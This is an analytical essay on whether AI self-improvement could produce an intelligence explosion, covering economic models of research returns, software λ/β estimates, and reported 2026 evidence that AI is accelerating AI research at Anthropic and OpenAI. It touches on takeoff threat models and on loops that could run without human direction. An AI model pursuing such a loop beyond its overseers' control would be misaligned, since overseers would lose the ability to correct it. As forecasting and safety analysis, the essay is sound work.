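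But an inequality supports only a modest conclusion. It gives some reason to think that there was no barrier between animal and human intelligence, and engineers have since confirmed much of that directly by building systems that match people at a good deal of intellectual work. It doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, or how long each round of improvement will take, and a takeoff in weeks depends on both. To estimate how much effort further progress takes, we need evidence from researchers who were already working near the limits of existing knowledge.

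## What the history of technology shows about returns to research

Economists have found that in nearly every field, it takes more and more research effort to keep a technology improving. If the same is true of AI systems that do AI research, each improvement will take more effort than the last, and self-improvement may slow down instead of accelerating.

### How much harder progress has become

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (working paper 2017, final version 2020). Bloom and colleagues treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If the number of researchers doubles while growth stays at 2% a year, each researcher adds half as much to the growth rate as before.

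"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers in a field by dividing its research spending by the average income of American men with university degrees, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. The paper's main example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a factor of between 8 and 26, and Intel's spending alone gives 347, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

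| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of US firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

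The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research. Cotton is the only case where research productivity may have risen, though research on some cancers also became more productive for about a decade before its productivity declined.

The last column, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time a technology doubles, its field needs 2^β times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. That is about 15% more for chips and more than ten times as many for the US economy. Each doubling made chips only slightly harder to improve, but the industry went through about 21 doublings, so its research productivity fell a long way.

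### Why AI might face the same trend

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Thorstad accepts that AI would have some advantages, such as the ability to master a large body of knowledge, but thinks that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so an AI would run out of them too.

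That seems right, but an intelligence explosion could happen even with diminishing returns. If each doubling of AI's efficiency makes the next one 15% harder but also doubles the amount of AI research, progress speeds up. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. But the amount of research also compounds over those rounds, so we have to compare how fast research and difficulty grow.

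His evidence from performance is that exponentially more computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in predicting weather and the shapes of proteins. This evidence has a different weakness, which is that the gains in rating look small partly because the scale is logarithmic, as with the chess programs that Vassar described.

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argued in a 2017 essay that science is itself a self-improving system. Scientists use mathematics, instruments and computers that earlier scientists produced, yet scientific progress hasn't accelerated explosively. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's conclusion that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (a sigmoidal curve climbs and then levels off). In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet makes a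 similar argument from the number of scientists, which has grown exponentially while progress has, in his view, stayed linear.

In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that systems improving themselves is "absolutely a real thing", but that it seldom leads to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Whether science progresses linearly depends on how we count discoveries. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly and Crivello's reply that civilization has already "gone exponential" could therefore describe the same history. Chollet's stronger point is that growth has not accelerated, even with vastly more scientists and much better tools.

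In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that Go programs had just improved very quickly without redesigning themselves, and that the civilization of 2017 would look magical to people from 1517. Go shows that progress on one problem can be abrupt. But a Go program can generate its own practice games and determine the winner immediately, so it avoids most of the bottlenecks Chollet had in mind.

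Hanson compares minds to cities, which improve by getting many details right. This comparison also suggests slow progress. Suppose a mind's performance is the sum of a thousand equally important parts. An AI that made one part ten times better would improve the whole by less than 1%. This is a good reason to doubt that a single insight would produce a huge leap, but a weaker reason to doubt a fast takeoff, because many AI researchers could work on all thousand parts at once.

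### Returns without the loop

Yudkowsky replied more generally to this kind of evidence in a 2008 post, "Sustained Strong Recursion", and again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. As in his objection to extending Moore's law, he argued that chips improved while the brains of the engineers who designed them stayed the same. The record therefore shows returns to research without the feedback loop that would exist if the engineers ran on their own chips, like the AIs in Solomonoff's example.

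Suppose that chip research had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling of transistors would then have doubled the research effort, when only 15% more was needed to keep up the pace, according to figures from Bloom and colleagues. Progress would have become about three-quarters faster with every doubling. Even for Intel alone, each doubling required only about 31% more effort. So although chips are the most famous example of diminishing returns, the returns would have been high enough for an explosion if this feedback loop had existed.

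The figures for the whole economy support the opposite conclusion. If each doubling of productivity had doubled the number of researchers, growth would have slowed sharply, because the economy would have needed more than ten times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

The calculation for chips is probably too favourable. Chip designers benefited from progress in other fields, such as materials science, which would not have sped up just because the designers did. They also needed factories that now cost billions of dollars each. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so the doublings could not have continued for long. Still, the calculation shows that falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

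### Letting AI supply the labour

Economists combine diminishing returns with Yudkowsky's loop by using an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β has the same meaning as in the table above, where Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1.

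With a fixed number of human researchers, A is raised to the power 1 − β. This exponent is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate falls. In Jones's model, steady growth continues only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency, meaning how much research work it gets out of each computer. With a fixed stock of computers C, the amount of research labour is L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

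dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r, where the growth exponent r is 1 + λ − β. The exponent would be 1 if ideas never got harder to find and the amount of labour never changed. AI labour adds λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra AI labour makes progress 52% faster, while harder ideas make it 24% slower. The growth rate rises by about 15%, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, harder ideas make progress 43% slower. The growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling, and r is 0.8. A fairly modest change in β can therefore switch growth from speeding up to slowing down. By the estimates in the table, r would be 1.8 for chips and −1.4 for the whole economy.

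Some papers, such as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), report the ratio λ/β instead. This ratio is 1.5 in the example with a β of 0.4, and 0.75 in the other. Growth still speeds up when the ratio is above 1, which is the same as the condition λ > β in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). How sharply it speeds up also depends on β. The growth exponent is 1 + β × (λ/β − 1), so a ratio of 1.5 gives an exponent of 1.2 if β is 0.4, but only 1.05 if β is 0.1.

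Economists use the ratio λ/β because it is much easier to measure than λ or β separately. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology, A, is δL^λ A^(−β), where L is research effort. For this rate to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. So if both have grown steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

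### Estimates for software

Several researchers have estimated this ratio for software. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used data on computer chess. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several kinds of software, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied image recognition, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied image recognition and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects these results and adds a new estimate.

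| Estimate | Software | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Slightly faster staff growth would have put Tadepalli's figure below 1. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. If staff had grown threefold, the ratio would have been about 0.84.

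The figure for efficiency is even less certain. Tadepalli based it mainly on the decline in the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and inferred that decline from the prices of openly available models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly progress that range from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1.

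Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough for growth in AI capability to speed up without more people or computers. They multiplied three quantities:

- the ratio λ/β, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year
- how much AI's capability improves when its software becomes more efficient
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable

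They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that the loop is strong enough if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points that the company's models had gained since early 2025.

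Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speed-up, but also that the effect of each point has been growing. Their conclusion also depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough to pass it. We therefore can't tell from these data whether AI research had already passed the threshold.

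### Computing power, data and human tasks

AI researchers need computers to run experiments, which the simplest version of the model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can't do so easily, research effort levels off when experiments become the bottleneck, no matter how many AI researchers there are. The contribution of λ disappears and r falls to 1 − β. In the favourable example above, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

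In an intermediate case, research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and each can partly replace the other. Doubling labour alone then has an effect of λ/2 instead of λ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 0.9, so even under this milder limit progress slows down instead of exploding. Cunningham and colleagues say that Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

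More efficient software could also ease the shortage, because the same computers could run more experiments. But this helps only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test their ideas on models as large as the best existing ones, and those models keep growing, the number of experiments they can run may not rise.

Training has a similar problem. Algorithms have improved more for large models than for small ones, so part of the measured progress may depend on growing computing power. If companies stopped adding computers, new algorithms might soon bring much smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train larger ones. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of computers might look for different improvements and find them.

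Data may also be a limit. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers can probably gain from filtering out poor text only once, but they can keep creating new practice tasks for AI, and AI could help design them.

There are also tasks that AI can't yet do. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model includes this case, but it also allows extra work on some research tasks to partly make up for less work on others. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli considers most likely, automating nine-tenths of the tasks could raise research effort as much as 370-fold. That would take practically unlimited AI labour, and the remaining tasks would still limit the gain.

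Growth therefore keeps accelerating only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli used the length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate how quickly it will take over human tasks, and concluded that the pace is probably fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain quantity from its plausible range. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so 49% may be too high even as a rough guide.

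Other feedback loops might make up for a weak one. More capable AI earns money, which buys more computers and data. Davidson and three co-authors worked out in 2026 how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use their method. In the simplest case, the strengths of the loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and an economic one of 0.4 would together pass the threshold of 1, though neither would alone. But the economic loop includes building factories and power stations, so it would be much slower.

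### What would change when machines do the research

These estimates all measure returns to effort, the use of history that Yudkowsky accepted, rather than extending a curve over time. But they assume that returns measured on human researchers apply to AI. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption openly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power into a single quantity, research effort, so they can use past data on people to calculate what AI would achieve.

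β is the more likely of the two exponents to carry over to AI, because it depends mainly on the problems being researched. But it also depends partly on the researchers. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. An AI company only has to train a model once and can then make as many copies as its computers can run, so β could be somewhat lower for AI than for people.

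It is harder to tell which way λ would change. Davidson and a co-author wrote *rebooting the singularity* in reply to critics such as Thorstad. In the discussion of the piece, the co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented AI researcher. A company that hires more people eventually has to settle for less able ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. A commenter objected that the copies would share all her blind spots. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition as developers use more AI agents on a problem.

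Speed could lower λ too. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows over decades, and in an explosion effort might double within weeks. But AIs could share results almost immediately, which might prevent much of the duplication between human laboratories.

A bigger problem, as Ord pointed out, is that L measures the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli cites Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli's model avoids this for research as a whole by treating some tasks as beyond weaker systems, but it still lets quantity replace quality within each task. We can't learn from past research how much faster progress would be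 with researchers far more intelligent than any human, because there have never been any.

The change we can predict most confidently is that the main shortage in research will shift from skilled people to computers. AI companies have competed for a small number of skilled people, and their research effort has grown through hiring as well as through buying more computers. A company with a million AIs doing research would have plenty of labour but far too few computers to test all its ideas. Its progress would depend on how much those AIs could work out without experiments. We have little evidence about that, because researchers have never had so much capacity for thinking relative to their capacity for testing.

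## How AI now contributes to its own development

AI companies already delegate much of their research work to AI, so part of the self-improvement loop that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about now exists. The loop is incomplete because people still supply most of the ideas. Nearly all the data about it belongs to the companies.

### Where AI improves AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and the programs around a model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Each improvement helps produce the next only after a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new technology into chip factories and making a stock of chips take many months, and building new factories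 takes years.

| What AI improves | Length of one round | Does it reach the AI's own algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | Hours to days | No, the network stays the same |
| Fine-tuning of a model | Days to months | Yes, it changes the weights |
| Chip kernels | Days to find, months to help train a new model | No, the same calculations run faster |
| Training methods | About three months | Yes, in a successor |
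| Chip technology | Many months | No |
| Chip factories | Years | No |

The times for surrounding software and for kernels come from two systems that appeared in May 2025. Writing code is probably AI's largest contribution at present, but it has no row of its own because researchers need code for the work in every row. Two rows describe changes at what Yudkowsky called the cognitive level. Both changes happen through training, not by an AI reading and rewriting its own algorithms, as he imagined in 2008.

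One of the two systems was Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. A kernel is a small program that does a basic calculation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%, or about a day in a three-month run. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power, and it simplified a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. Improving Gemini also improves AlphaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains from this feedback loop moderate and said that each round took months.

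The other was the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the software around a language model. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real programs, from 20% to 50%. A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours a round. Scores rose less when the researchers had only the original version make changes, so the improvements did help it find further improvements. But the new software could only make better use of abilities the language model already had. In 2026, some of the same researchers published a successor, Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes but still doesn't change the language model's network.

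Other systems in 2026 worked on the training process itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose work Ord cites as an example of AI improving AI, had an agent spend two days adjusting how a small language model was trained. The agent found about twenty useful changes, which together cut the time to train a larger model by 11%.

AI makes smaller gains where people have already searched hard for improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Volunteers in a public contest had already cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cut it further. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each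 1%. METR estimated that even the best AI was more cost-effective than a person only for budgets up to $3,300. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy would lead us to expect such small gains, though the models have since improved.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tries to measure how AI affects a whole company's research. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they had test scores for unreleased models, training records and time with staff, but they did not ask to try the unreleased models and were not able to.

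Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

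That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which may make the later change look larger than it is.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

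In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. If research effort had grown twelvefold, and λ is 0.6, progress should have sped up more than fourfold. Doubling the pace takes only about three times the effort, and another estimate of the gain is closer to threefold. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Either the polls overstate the gain, or researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments.

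METR wrote about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

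METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about these limits several times as it got more information. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. This redaction matters most because outsiders have to take METR's word about the limits, whereas they can at least dispute the index.

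The record suggests that Anthropic has understated its progress in public, even though it is about to sell shares and might be expected to exaggerate. In August it told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but in the private version of the same document it called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

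On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic extrapolated, relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen current models do.

### A smaller change at OpenAI

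OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

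A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that researchers' use of agents also rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent working days per researcher per day. It adds that on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024.

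We can't conclude that AI helps Anthropic and not OpenAI, because the two companies use different versions of the index and compare different periods. Also, agent use at OpenAI grew mostly after May 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would largely miss its effects. But the OpenAI figures make it risky to generalize from a doubling at Anthropic to AI in general.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

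Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but are much worse at choosing goals. Most of the other evidence confirms this gap.

In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could test whether a method worked instead of judging in advance whether it was promising.

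*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested that kind of judgment by asking models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, but with so few pairs it would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, so this is weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is small and people often disagree with the labels, but the results give no sign that judgment is improving along with the ability to run experiments.

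Interviews at OpenAI suggest slightly more change in where research ideas come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers who work on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

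AI's weaker judgment may matter less than it seems, because an AI can make up for it by testing ten ideas where a good researcher would test two. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. This approach stops working when each experiment needs a large share of the company's computers. Checking the results also takes time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

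### Whether the loop sustains itself

On present evidence, people still direct AI research, and nobody has shown a self-improvement loop that would continue without them. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that its independent contributions would soon grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) compares the company's system to a research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

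The evidence rules out the stronger sceptical view that AI makes no real difference to the pace of AI research, and counts against the idea that computing power is so scarce that extra labour is useless. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made Davidson think the first step was much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because although a twofold speed-up without running out of computing power refutes the strictest views about bottlenecks, he had always found it more plausible that bottlenecks would appear later. He became somewhat more optimistic about the third, because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which made gains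 easier to find.

Davidson therefore took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A pace that has doubled once might double again or stay where it is. To tell which, we would want to know how better AI affects the pace when the numbers of people and computers stay fixed, but Anthropic didn't hold either number fixed.

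Even if sceptics are right about software, AI progress could still accelerate through feedback loops that include chip technology and chip production. Forethought put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with chip production as well, assuming regulation or conflict did not interfere. The loops involving chips are slower, so an explosion that depended on them would start gradually.

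In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests exaggerate what AI can do. He compares forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, and finds that real research is messier and that agents can only handle much shorter tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

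Naam's case is strong on the level of ability, since a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is far from what public tests suggest. His case is less clear on the rate of change. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by that measure the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled within seven months. The company warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, which could have raised or lowered the figures.

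### What each side had led people to expect

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to start suddenly in one project, with perhaps only a month or an hour between a mediocre self-improver and a great one. AlphaEvolve was a mediocre self-improver in May 2025. Eighteen months later, AI contributes far more to its own development, but the change has come in steps that people could follow. This counts against his account of how self-improvement would start.

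The path looks more like Christiano's gradual crossover. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. METR's estimate for October was a doubling in the overall pace of progress, which is harder to achieve than a doubling in engineering speed.

But if METR is right, the people who correctly predicted that AI would gradually speed up its own development underestimated the pace. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had predicted that AI might double the speed of research engineering by early 2027. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, expected overall progress to become only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Zvi.

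Gradual self-improvement could still be fast or dangerous. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. According to the magazine, this remains an unusual view even among people who worry about such risks.

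Hanson expected progress to come from many small insights and to spread across many firms. The first prediction has held up well. Faster kernels, better file-editing tools and twenty adjustments to a training program are the kind of detail he had in mind, and as far as outsiders can tell, no single insight explains the speed-up. The second prediction is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in similar ways, and neither is far ahead of the other. But a few firms do most of the work, and they now resemble UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that kept its best tools for itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that these models produced the gains METR described.

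Those dates also imply that a new model appears roughly every month or two. That interval is shorter than Forethought's three months, but it is not necessarily the generation time. If the company was training several models at once, the first may have contributed little to the last.

None of this shows who is right about the stage when AI does nearly all the research. Yudkowsky also allowed for a slow start, and one year is too short to tell whether this burst of improvement will run out, as Hanson thought most such bursts do.

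Christiano's illustration would be easier to check. In it, the pace of research doubles once, again within six months, and again within three. If the first doubling was complete in October 2026, the second is due by about April 2027 and the third by July. If the pace was still only twice the original at the end of 2027, that would fit the view that returns diminish. A jump from twice to a hundred times the original pace within a few weeks would fit Yudkowsky's view.

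### Extending the trend of early 2025

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025). The paper introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, and that length had been doubling every seven months.

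Extended by twenty months, that trend would have given a horizon of about seven hours in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models reached up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. On the old trend, models would not have reached 27 hours until around the end of 2027.

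This acceleration began too early to be the effect of AI improving AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that METR found in November. So the trend steepened well before AI was doing much of the research, and the horizon of public models shows no clear acceleration during 2026. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, a method that people invented.

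The forum post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand as fast. Growth had not slowed by November. AI's help may have prevented a slowdown, but the horizon alone can't show whether it did.

A forecaster in March 2025 could have done much better by relying on the most recent data. The paper noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and a doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours, close to the actual figure. But the four-month estimate was then based on only about a year of data, and most sudden changes in a short series turn out to be noise.

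The measurements are also too rough to support fine distinctions. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours. METR has changed its tasks since 2025 as models became too capable for them. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that many of the original tasks were unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on them. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard for work that has to be reliable. These are good reasons not to equate a 27-hour horizon with the ability to do three days of somebody's job, but weaker reasons to doubt that ability is growing quickly, because an unrealistic test can still show improvement.

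Anthropic's index includes unreleased models, so it is a closer test of whether past trends still hold as AI contributes more to its own development. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic made about twice as much progress in the year after October 2025 as the earlier trend would have predicted. Zvi notes that the data from public models alone still fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the old trend before and after it. The case for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models. Outsiders who extrapolate from released models may therefore be using a trend that has already changed inside the company.

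The forecast for when public models will go from a 27-hour horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, depends heavily on which trend one extends. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach it in autumn 2027. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028. If the doubling time halved again, they would reach it in spring 2027.
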